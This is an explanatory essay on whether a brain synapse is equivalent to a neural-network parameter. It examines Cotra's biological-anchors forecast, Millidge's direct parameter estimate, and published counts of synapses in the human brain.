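# Is a brain synapse equivalent to a neural network parameter?

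## What does it mean to equate a synapse with a parameter?

A synapse is a contact through which one nerve cell influences another. A parameter is a number that training sets in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Learning changes both, and both far outnumber the cells or units they connect. People therefore often treat the two as interchangeable and count a brain with roughly 100 trillion synapses as a network with roughly 100 trillion parameters.

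The assumption matters because the synapse count is one of the few figures available for guessing how large an artificial model would have to be to match a person. Brain-based forecasts, such as Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, depend on such guesses. If a synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, or to a tenth of one, the estimated size of the model and the computing needed to train it change accordingly.

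### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals to other cells. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides it into three working parts. The dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons. The soma, or cell body, combines those signals, and the axon, a long fibre, carries the output onward. The output consists of spikes, which are voltage pulses of about 100 millivolts that last one or two milliseconds. A given neuron's spikes all look much the same, so only their number and timing carry information, not their shape.

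A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron meets a dendrite or the soma of another. At the most common type, the chemical synapse, a tiny gap separates the two cells. When a spike reaches the end of the axon, it triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. These bind to receptors on the receiving cell, causing channels to open and ions to flow in, which briefly shifts the cell's voltage. The shift brings the cell closer to firing a spike of its own if the synapse is excitatory, and further from firing if it is inhibitory. The size of this effect is the synaptic strength. Synaptic plasticity refers to changes in strength and to the growth and loss of synapses. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (Tee and Taylor, 2021) describes the common belief in the field that the brain stores memories through such changes, then questions it.

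One spike at one synapse does very little. Gerstner and colleagues put the typical excitatory shift at around 1 millivolt, while the threshold for firing lies 20 to 30 millivolts above the resting voltage. Some 20 to 50 spikes therefore have to arrive within a short time before the neuron fires. As long as only a few arrive, their effects simply add:

u(t) = u_rest + ε₁(t − t₁) + ε₂(t − t₂) + …

Here u(t) is the receiving neuron's voltage at time t, u_rest is its resting voltage, and each ε term is the change in voltage that follows a spike at one synapse. The spikes arrive at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The changes no longer simply add once the voltage reaches the threshold, where the neuron produces a full spike.

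### Artificial units and their parameters

An artificial network consists of units, which its inventors modelled loosely on neurons. The usual unit computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs. Each weight w sets how much its input counts, and the bias b is a constant added to the sum. The function f is fixed in advance; a common choice returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The weights and the bias are the unit's parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors.

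Suppose a unit has three inputs, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of −0.4. Inputs of 1, 0 and 2 give a sum of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is also the output. If the second input rises from 0 to 1, the sum drops to −0.4 and the output is zero. The negative weight acts like an inhibitory synapse, and the bias acts like a threshold that the weighted inputs must exceed.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets this formula beside a picture of a neuron that it calls "cartoonish." The parts of the two are usually matched as follows.

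| In the brain | In the artificial unit |
| --- | --- |
| Spikes arriving from another neuron | Input, x |
| Synaptic strength | Weight, w |
| Voltage shifts adding up in the dendrites and soma | Weighted sum |
| Firing threshold | Bias, b, together with f |
| Spikes leaving along the axon | Output, y |

(The textbook places the summing in the cell's nucleus. What adds up is the voltage across the cell membrane, and the soma, where Gerstner and colleagues put this step, is the better match.)

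The whole comparison depends on the second row. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019), a primer for biologists, likewise matches weights with the strengths of incoming connections. In the voltage equation, the size of each ε corresponds to w in the artificial unit, but ε is a curve that rises and decays over time, while w is a single number.

Synapses and weights also differ in other ways. Training can change a weight from positive to negative, but an excitatory synapse cannot change sign in this way because real neurons follow Dale's law. Kriegeskorte and Golan state this law as the rule that a neuron has the same chemical action at all its outgoing synapses. Weights also stay constant once training ends, as Tee and Taylor point out, while synapses keep changing, partly through noise. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired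 computing, adds that each step of transmission at a synapse is probabilistic, whereas a computer can copy a digital weight perfectly. Michael Guerzhoy, in lecture slides for the University of Toronto, labels the comparison "Only an Analogy", partly because a synapse is more complicated than a single weight.

That is surely right, but it doesn't settle how much a synapse contributes. The extra machinery may add to the contribution, or it may only keep the cell alive. Randomness could well reduce the contribution.

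The matching also explains why the comparison runs between synapses and parameters in the first place. In a fully connected layer, every input feeds every unit. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, such a layer has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights, plus one bias for each of its 1,000 units, or 1,001,000 parameters in all. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) gives the general rule for a network of such layers:

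P = m₁ × (m₀ + 1) + m₂ × (m₁ + 1) + …

P is the number of parameters, m₀ is the number of inputs, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers of units in successive layers. The added 1 accounts for the bias, which acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

Biases make up a larger share of the parameters in a small network. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives an example with three inputs followed by layers of six, three and one units, with 39 weights and 10 biases in total. But the number of weights grows with the product of neighbouring layer sizes, while the number of biases grows only with their sum, so nearly all the parameters in any wide network are connection weights. Similarly, synapses outnumber neurons in the brain because each neuron connects to a great many others.

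Neurons are therefore the wrong thing to compare with parameters. The counterpart of a neuron is a unit, and each unit in the large layer above has 1,001 parameters. Equating neurons with parameters would therefore be off by a factor of about a thousand, even before considering biology. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the factor depends on how many inputs a unit has, and in the first layer of the small network it is only four. In both brains and artificial networks, the results of learning are also stored mostly in the connections. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) describes synapses as both the computing units and the memory units of the brain. In an artificial network, the machine has to store the weights, while a unit in most digital systems is, as Olin-Ammentorp observes, just a set of software instructions with no physical existence.

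### Three senses of equivalence

Calling a synapse equivalent to a parameter can mean that each is one adjustable connection (equivalence by count), that each stores the same number of bits (equivalence by information), or that each contributes the same amount to what the whole system can do (equivalence by performance). People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true while another is false.

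Equivalence by count is the weakest form of equivalence. It requires only that each synapse have one adjustable strength, to match the one weight on each artificial connection. But an artificial network can have more connections than parameters. In a recurrent network, units feed their outputs back into the network at the next time step. Kriegeskorte and Golan show how to unfold such a network into an ordinary layered one, with a fresh copy of the units and weights for every step. A network of 1,000 weights unfolded over ten steps has 10,000 connections but still only 1,000 parameters, because training sets a single value for all ten copies of each weight.

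The second sense requires a measure of information. If something can be in any of N distinguishable states, specifying its state takes log₂ N bits, so two states take 1 bit and sixteen take 4. Bits add across independent parts, so 1,000 weights with sixteen possible values each can hold 4,000 bits. Two strengths count as one state if noise makes them impossible to tell apart. The formula applies when all states are equally likely. If a few are much more common than the rest, the average information is lower.

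Suppose, for illustration, that a synapse could only be weak or strong, while a weight could take sixteen values. The two would be equivalent by count but not by information, since the weight would store four times as many bits. Something similar happens within artificial networks. Developers used to store each weight in 32 or 64 bits, and Olin-Ammentorp reports that they can now use as few as 4. A network that goes from 32 bits per weight to 4 keeps all its parameters but takes up an eighth of the storage.

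Equivalence by performance matters most for sizing a future model, and it is the hardest kind to establish. The number and precision of a network's parameters don't determine what it can do. An untrained network has all its parameters, set to random values, but is useless. The way the parameters are arranged also matters. According to Kriegeskorte and Golan, a recurrent network can classify still images better than a feedforward one with the same number of parameters, because it reuses its weights. Deep networks can also capture many natural functions with fewer weights than shallow ones.

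Conversely, networks with different numbers of weights can perform equally well. A network with 1,000 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units has two million weights. If the function f is left out, a single layer with one million weights can compute exactly the same thing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

*Parameter vs Synapse?*, a post on an online discussion forum, suggests testing for equal performance between brain tissue and an artificial network by starting with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and asking how many parameters a trained model needs to do what it does. The comparison is at least conceivable because the early layers of image-recognition networks seem to detect edges in a similar way. The post treats it as plausible either that the brain learns by some method better than backpropagation, the standard procedure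 for working out how each weight should change, or that it runs a clumsy approximation of backpropagation.

The proposal is sensible, but a network that matched the retina at finding edges might still miss other things the retina does, and then its parameter count would be too low. The retina is also a single specialised tissue, so an estimate based on it may not apply to the whole brain.

A reply to the post argues that a digital equivalent can leave out any detail of a synapse that never affects when the next cell fires. This seems correct for equivalence in the performance sense, provided that effects on later learning also count. Experiments are still needed to determine which details matter.

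### Parameters per synapse

All of this disagreement can go into one number. Parameters per synapse, written k here, is the number of artificial parameters for which one synapse stands in a given estimate. If S is the number of synapses, the implied parameter count is

P = k × S

The simple assumption sets k to 1, and P is then the synapse count itself.

The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse, k, depends on the sense of equivalence. If we are only counting connections, k is 1 almost by definition. If we are comparing information, k is the bits per synapse divided by the bits per parameter. For example, if a synapse had eight distinguishable strengths, or 3 bits, and a parameter held 6 bits, k would be one half. If we are comparing performance, k is the number of parameters in the smallest trained network that matches a piece of brain tissue, divided by the number of synapses in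 that tissue. There is no reason to expect these three values to agree.

Published arguments often shift from one sense of the equivalence to another. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes building very large networks directly into hardware, bases its "biology counting argument" on the number of synapses in the brain. It then argues that human-level intelligence may need more parameters than the brain has synapses, because real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) raises a similar objection to forecasts that count one synapse as one parameter, which is only a single number.

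Both arguments start with a count and then correct it for performance, basing the correction on the complexity of the whole neuron. This stretches the meaning of k somewhat. If dendrites perform computation that a plain weighted sum omits, imitating one neuron takes extra parameters, which the calculation spreads over the neuron's synapses. That is reasonable as long as k is treated as an average. A value of 10 would not mean that a synapse contains ten adjustable numbers.

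## How did synapse counts enter AI forecasts?

Forecasters first used synapse counts to estimate how fast the brain computes, and only later began to derive parameter counts from the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known forecast to do so, doesn't get its parameter count by counting synapses.

### Estimating the brain's speed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, traces the practice of measuring AI against biological milestones to work by Good in 1966. In their classic forecasts, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. They measured that power in calculations per second, so neither needed to know how many parameters a program would have.

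Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed such estimates for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra also worked. He found that the most common method credits a fixed amount of computation to every spike that arrives at a synapse:

B = S × r × c

The brain's computation per second, B, can be estimated as B = S × r × c, where S is the number of synapses, r is the average number of spikes reaching each synapse per second, and c is the computation credited to each spike. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark made similar estimates with different inputs.

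| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or calculations per synapse per second | Result per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ synapse operations |
| Freitas (1996) | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ bits, or about 10¹² operations on 64-bit numbers |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | about 10¹⁷ operations, at 5 bits per signal |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
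| Tegmark (2017) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ FLOP |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from their different units. Carlsmith attributes most of it to people's choices of synapse count and firing rate, since they hardly disagreed about the method. He therefore calls the estimates strongly correlated, meaning that none of them is reliable if the method is wrong.

Moravec is often mentioned together with Kurzweil, but he made his estimate differently. In 1988 he estimated that doing the retina's job would take about 10⁹ calculations per second, and he scaled that up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It starts from what a piece of tissue does, much like the retina test for equal performance described earlier.

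### Cotra's route to a parameter count

Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to suffice. He doesn't claim that the brain performs operations like these, or that less computing power would be too little.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used these figures to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, one that would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For the model, she raised this tenfold to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, to allow for the state of artificial architectures in 2020.

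A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that much data is three or four words. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's framework repeats her example of a model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also reads a thousand times as many words. The model therefore uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does per second.

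To get from computation to parameters, Cotra needed to know how much computation each parameter does per second. She split this into two factors.

One is the number of FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. In a plain feedforward network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, so the earlier layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would need about two million FLOP per pass. Convolutional networks use each parameter in more operations because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Cotra put the usual range at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. Some image models exceed this range, but she thought they were less representative of a transformative model.

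The other factor is the number of forward passes per second at human speed, and synapses first enter the estimate here. Citing Carlsmith, Cotra notes that each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses handles a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. If parameters are broadly analogous to synapses, the model should use each parameter about that often. She also considers that people speak about 2.5 words per second, read about 4 and type slightly more than one, so a model that handled one word per pass would need a few passes per second. Human reaction times run from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots and competitive gamers, which would mean 4 to 10 passes per second. She settles on a range of 0.1 to 10 passes per second.

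Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.1 FLOP per second for each parameter, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1,000. Dividing 10¹⁶ by these figures gives a model size of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10¹⁵, but Cotra went lower. Models with fewer parameters need less training data, so she expected researchers to get as much computation out of each parameter as they could. She took her whole probability distribution for computation and shifted it down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30:

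P ≈ 10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴

Cotra compares her parameter estimate with the number of synapses only after she has calculated it. She remarks that the estimate, 3 × 10¹⁴, is slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the human brain. She did not simply set parameters equal to synapses, as is commonly believed. In her calculation, she used the synapses' firing rate as one of three arguments for the number of passes.

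The firing rate has little effect on the central estimate either. Only this comparison, of the three, goes below one pass per second. Without it, the range would be about 1 to 10 passes per second, and the highest parameter count would be 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁷. The geometric midpoint of 1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second is about 30, which is the divisor Cotra used anyway.

One of the derivation's weaker assumptions is that computation and parameters keep a steady ratio. Cotra describes the ratio as a rough empirical pattern and gives exceptions in both directions. The chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of computation relative to the number of learned parameters it used to judge positions, while mixture-of-experts models such as GShard use only a small fraction of their parameters in each pass. If a model used a tenth of its parameters at 2 FLOP each, it would average 0.2 FLOP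 per parameter per pass, which is below the bottom of Cotra's range. The same amount of computation would then correspond to a much larger parameter count.

### How independent is the agreement?

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters work out to between 0.3 and 3 parameters per synapse. This seems to be good support for the simple assumption of one parameter per synapse, because her argument did not rely on it.

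The support is much weaker than it looks, because her argument starts from an estimate of brain computation that is already based partly on a synapse count. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander traces Carlsmith's range partly to about 10¹⁵ synapses, each spiking about once a second. At one FLOP per spike, that is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The overlap is easy to see in the algebra. Let q be the number of FLOP per parameter per pass and n the number of passes per second. If B = S × r × c is the starting point, Cotra's steps amount to

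P = 10 × S × r × c ÷ (q × n)

Dividing both sides by S gives the parameters per synapse:

k = 10 × (r × c) ÷ (q × n)

The number of synapses cancels out, so k is one third for any synapse count, given one spike per second, one FLOP per spike and her divisor of 30 for q × n. If the brain had a tenth as many synapses, the estimated brain computation and the parameter count would both fall tenfold, and they would match the new synapse count as well as they did the old one.

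So the match can't confirm the synapse count, and it is little evidence of what a synapse can do. It arises because the 10 FLOP per second assigned to each synapse, after the tenfold adjustment, is not far from the 30 FLOP per second that Cotra expected for each parameter. The two figures are also partly linked, because she used the firing rate r as a guide to n.

The tenfold adjustment matters a lot here, as an example about mice in the same report shows. Cotra takes a mouse to have about 10¹² synapses and infers that its brain runs on 10¹² FLOP per second, assuming that mouse neurons fire as often as human ones and that each spike represents the same amount of computation. She then considers a model about a tenth that size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. She makes no tenfold adjustment because she supposes, for the sake of argument, that artificial architectures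 are as good as natural ones. A tenth of a mouse brain has 10¹¹ synapses, so she is allowing one parameter for every 33 synapses, whereas one parameter per synapse would give 10¹¹ parameters.

Anyone who thinks a synapse is worth more than one parameter can account for that by raising c, the number of FLOP per spike. In 2005, Kurzweil assumed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions in the dendrites, and reached an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. In Cotra's derivation, raising c from one to 1,000 would multiply the parameter count by 1,000 even though the number of synapses stayed the same.

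Some estimates of the brain's computing speed don't depend on counting synapses. Moravec based his estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second on the retina. In 2019 Eric Drexler compared the computing needs of several deep learning systems, including ones for speech recognition and translation, with those of the brain, and suggested that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. Applying Cotra's steps to these two figures gives about 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

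Here a match with the synapse count provides some evidence, but not much. Carlsmith gave functional estimates less weight than those based on the brain's mechanisms, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. The two results are also compatible with anything from 0.03 to 3 parameters per synapse, depending on where the synapse count falls in Carlsmith's range.

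### The training formula

Cotra needed a parameter count because, in her model, it determines how much data training takes. Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation in FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. Epoch AI explains it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that turn P into the number of such horizons, or data points, that training requires. (The capital K has nothing to do with k, the number of parameters per synapse.)

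Part 2 of the report gives K and α probability distributions, and a worked example in Part 3 uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The example concerns a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. It has the size from the mouse comparison, and Cotra assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(The report prints 10¹¹ inside the power where the parameter count belongs. That would give about 4 × 10²⁶, whereas Cotra's stated total of 2 × 10²⁵ matches 3 × 10⁹.)

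Because α is below 1, data grows more slowly than parameters. The model in the example needs about 22 data points per parameter, while one with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs only about 2. The value of α was one of the first parts of the formula to be questioned. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind published its Chinchilla results on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that under these results data grows in direct proportion to parameters, so α is 1. He noted that this raises the training compute tenfold for a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time.

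The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years possible, and split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The median training requirements were about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP, respectively. Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. Putting Cotra's central values for F, H and P into the formula, with the K and α from the example, gives about 2 × 10³² for the short horizon. Her medians can differ from such results because she combined whole probability distributions rather than multiplying single values.

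According to Epoch AI, Cotra put 65% of her weight on these three hypotheses. The others don't use a brain-sized parameter count. One of them, the genome anchor, sets P to about 750 million, roughly the number of bytes of information in the human genome.

The largest known error in her forecast was in the rate of algorithmic progress, not the parameter count. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, which he compares with a figure of 200%.

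### Counting synapses directly

The direct method, which is much shorter, converts a synapse count into a parameter count using a chosen value for k, usually 1. Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, used it in 2022 to estimate that the whole brain has 10 to 30 trillion parameters.

He began with 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebrum, which he treats as the cortex, and 70 billion in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Millidge used the low end because other types of neuron probably have fewer:

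16 billion neurons × 1,000 synapses = 16 trillion synapses

The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons but adds little to Millidge's estimate. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells, which he credits with about 5 synapses each, or some 350 billion in total. It also has about 15 million Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each. Millidge put the whole cerebellum at 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Multiplying the brain's 86 billion neurons by a single average synapse count would have given the cerebellum more than four times as many parameters as the cortex. For the final total, he multiplied 20 billion neurons outside the cerebellum by 1,000 synapses each to get 20 trillion, added about 1 trillion for the cerebellum, and put a range around the result.

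Millidge set k to 1 but discussed why it might be different. Synapses are noisy and probably hold fewer bits than a 32-bit weight, which would lower k. They can also change on both fast and slow timescales, unlike an ordinary weight, which would raise it. He thought adjustable properties of the whole neuron made little difference, because even five extra parameters per neuron would be few compared with 1,000 or more synapses. He had no good model for dendrites. Rough parity between language models and the brain's language areas encouraged him to treat synapses and model parameters as similar, and he said he would be surprised if his conclusions were off by more than one or two orders of magnitude.

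This openness is an advantage of the direct method. A reader who thinks a synapse is worth ten parameters can multiply Millidge's total by ten. In Cotra's derivation, the same reader would first have to work out which combination of firing rate, FLOP per spike, FLOP per parameter and architecture adjustment produces her k. But the direct method uses no other evidence, so if the synapse count is wrong, the parameter count is wrong by the same factor. Cotra's parameter count could in principle rest on functional estimates alone.

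Cotra's central figure is 10 to 30 times higher than Millidge's, almost entirely because she assumes more synapses rather than more parameters per synapse. With 10¹⁵ synapses, her figure works out to a third of a parameter per synapse, which is less than he allows. Millidge's synapse count depends mostly on his choice of 1,000 synapses per neuron. At 10,000, the top of the range he quotes for pyramidal cells, the cortex alone would have 160 trillion synapses.

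## How many synapses does the human brain have?

The adult human brain probably has about 200 trillion synapses, though the number could be twice as high. The best estimates cover only the neocortex, the folded outer part that takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, and extrapolate from tiny samples. Even so, they suggest that Millidge's figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron is about ten times too low for the cortex.

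### Two ways to count

Researchers can estimate the number of synapses in a brain region by multiplying the density of synapses in a sample by the region's volume, or by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron.

Measuring density takes an electron microscope and very thin slices of tissue. A large synapse extends through more slices than a small one, so a count of everything visible in one slice would include too many large ones. The disector method avoids this by comparing two neighbouring slices and counting only the synapses that appear in the first but not in the second. *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* (2025) describes such a count in temporal cortex from four patients. DeFelipe, Marco and colleagues (1999), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the cerebral cortex*, give the formula:

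density = Q ÷ (a × h)

Synapse density is Q ÷ (a × h), where Q is the number of synapses counted, a is the area examined, and h is the distance between the slices. If three synapses in an area of 100 square micrometres are visible in one slice but not in the next, 0.07 micrometres away, the density is 3 ÷ (100 × 0.07), or about 0.43 synapses per cubic micrometre (430 million per cubic millimetre).

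The second method is quicker, but its neuron count and its number of synapses per neuron have to be consistent with each other. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in a Harvard database, quotes a 2005 article by Drachman that gives the neocortex 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion in total. A 2024 review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, estimates only 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons. Combining 16 billion neurons with Drachman's 7,000 synapses gives 112 trillion. But if the 7,000 came from dividing a measured total by 20 billion, the lower neuron count should raise the number of synapses per neuron and leave the total at 140 trillion.

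An estimate can also be off by a factor of two. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because every synapse joins two cells. This is correct only if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. If it includes only incoming ones, each synapse has been counted just once, and halving gives half the correct total.

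### Counts of the neocortex

Tang and colleagues (2001) made the most informative direct count, in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*. They took one hemisphere from each of five young men's brains at autopsy and divided its neocortex into four regions. They estimated each region's volume, measured its synapse density with the disector, and multiplied the two. The average was 164 trillion synapses for the whole neocortex.

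The standard deviation between brains was 17% of the average, or about 28 trillion synapses. If the five men were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 130 to 200 trillion. With eight blocks of tissue per brain, sampling error accounted for 66% of the variance, so the true standard deviation between the men may be only about 10% of the average.

Synapses might also break down between death and preservation. Tang and colleagues tested this on a dog, a cow and three pigs, keeping the brains in conditions like those of human corpses. After two days, synapse density appeared to have dropped by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Five animals are too few to rule out a somewhat larger loss, but a loss big enough to change the order of magnitude of the synapse count is unlikely.

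*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg et al., 2003) gives a similar total of about 150 trillion. It combines several studies that used the same family of sampling methods, so the two figures may not be independent. The paper also reports that the number of neocortical neurons differs by less than 10% between the ages of 20 and 90, and that sex has a larger effect than age on the structures measured. An average from five young men may therefore be slightly off for other groups.

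### Where the range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ comes from

Carlsmith and Cotra both used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which many other authors also quote. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for the origin of this range for its page *Scale of the Human Brain* and found little support for it. One website gave the range without a citation. AI Impacts suspects that the lower end is the count for the neocortex alone, on the assumption that the neocortex has nearly all the brain's synapses.

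The upper end has weaker support. Wikipedia's 2015 figure of 7 × 10¹⁴ came from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. AI Impacts traced the 7,000 to Drachman, who had applied it only to the neocortex, which contains a minority of the brain's neurons. The same Wikipedia passage gave 10¹⁵ synapses for a three-year-old child and 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ for an adult.

Textbook figures for the cortex also vary. AI Impacts quotes 60 trillion synapses from Shepherd and 240 trillion from Koch. Part of the gap comes from their neuron counts, 10 billion for Shepherd and 20 billion for Koch. The rest comes from the number of synapses per neuron, which works out to 6,000 and 12,000. A higher estimate, 360 trillion, is based on 29,800 synapses per neuron. According to BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, that figure doesn't appear in the source cited for it.

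None of this evidence supports 10¹⁵ synapses for an adult. 10¹⁴ is also a little low, because it is below the average for the neocortex alone. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) still gives roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) for the whole brain.

### Adding up the regions

Millidge's sum by region can be redone with the higher cortical count. The table counts only incoming synapses, so none appears twice.

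| Cells | Number | Incoming synapses each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortical neurons | 16 billion | about 10,000 | 160 trillion |
| Cerebellar granule cells | 69 billion | about 5 | 0.35 trillion |
| Purkinje cells | 15 million | up to 200,000 | up to 3 trillion |

The 10,000 comes from dividing Tang and colleagues' total by 16 billion neurons. Granule cells again add very little, around 0.2% of the synapses, because their few short dendrites have room for only a handful of inputs. The last row includes the many outgoing contacts their axons make, mostly with Purkinje cells.

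The maximum number of synapses on a Purkinje cell is uncertain. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* (2024) found that human Purkinje cells have about 7.5 times as many spines as those of mice. Spines are the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses. *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (Masoli, Rizza and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier supposition of up to a million per cell. Even at a million synapses each, 15 million Purkinje cells would have 15 trillion, less than a tenth of the cortical total.

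Neuroscientists still argue about the total number of neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) questions whether anyone knows it, while *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the usual figure against criticism of its small samples and method. Uncertainty about the number of granule cells hardly affects the synapse count, since ten billion more of them would add only 50 billion synapses. The number of cortical neurons matters far more, and in a study cited by BioNumbers it ranged from 15 to 31 billion between people.

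The table's largest gap is the rest of the brain. Subtracting the neurons counted above from 86 billion leaves about 1 billion, but the source that BioNumbers cites puts 5 to 8 billion in the deeper forebrain alone. If each of these 1 to 8 billion neurons has 10,000 synapses, they add 10 to 80 trillion, which brings the whole-brain total to roughly 170 to 240 trillion.

AI Impacts estimates 180 to 320 trillion synapses by starting with 140 trillion in the neocortex and scaling up to the whole brain. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain by volume, which gives a multiplier of about 1.3, and accounts for 44% of its energy use, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. Neither share measures synapses directly, but the resulting range overlaps with the sum by region.

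### What electron microscopy adds

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut the sample into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, and software traced the cells and detected about 150 million synapses.

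Manual checks found that the software missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, while about 3% of its detections were false. After correcting for these errors and for confusion between the two types, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated that the sample has 102.5 million excitatory and 50.3 million inhibitory synapses. Applying the stated error rates directly gives a higher total, about 175 million. Their estimates work out to about 9,500 synapses for each of the sample's 16,087 neurons. At that ratio, 16 billion cortical neurons would have 152 trillion synapses, close to the count from five autopsied brains.

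The agreement is encouraging because the tissue and the counting procedure were both different. Still, the sample was one piece of one patient's brain. It looked normal under a light microscope, but the team could not rule out subtle effects of epilepsy or its treatment.

Estimates of synapse density agree less well. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' total works out to about 0.15 synapses per cubic micrometre. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports 0.41 in the human entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. It also cites 0.49 for layer III of Brodmann area 21, which is in the same part of the temporal lobe as the epilepsy patient's sample. A 2024 simulation, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, assumes 0.66 throughout the cortex.

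Part of the gap may arise because the cubic millimetre extends into white matter, which consists mainly of axons and has few synapses. The sample's neuron density is also about a third lower than earlier light-microscope studies found. The number of synapses per neuron is the safer figure to take from the sample, because anything that dilutes neurons and synapses equally leaves it unchanged.

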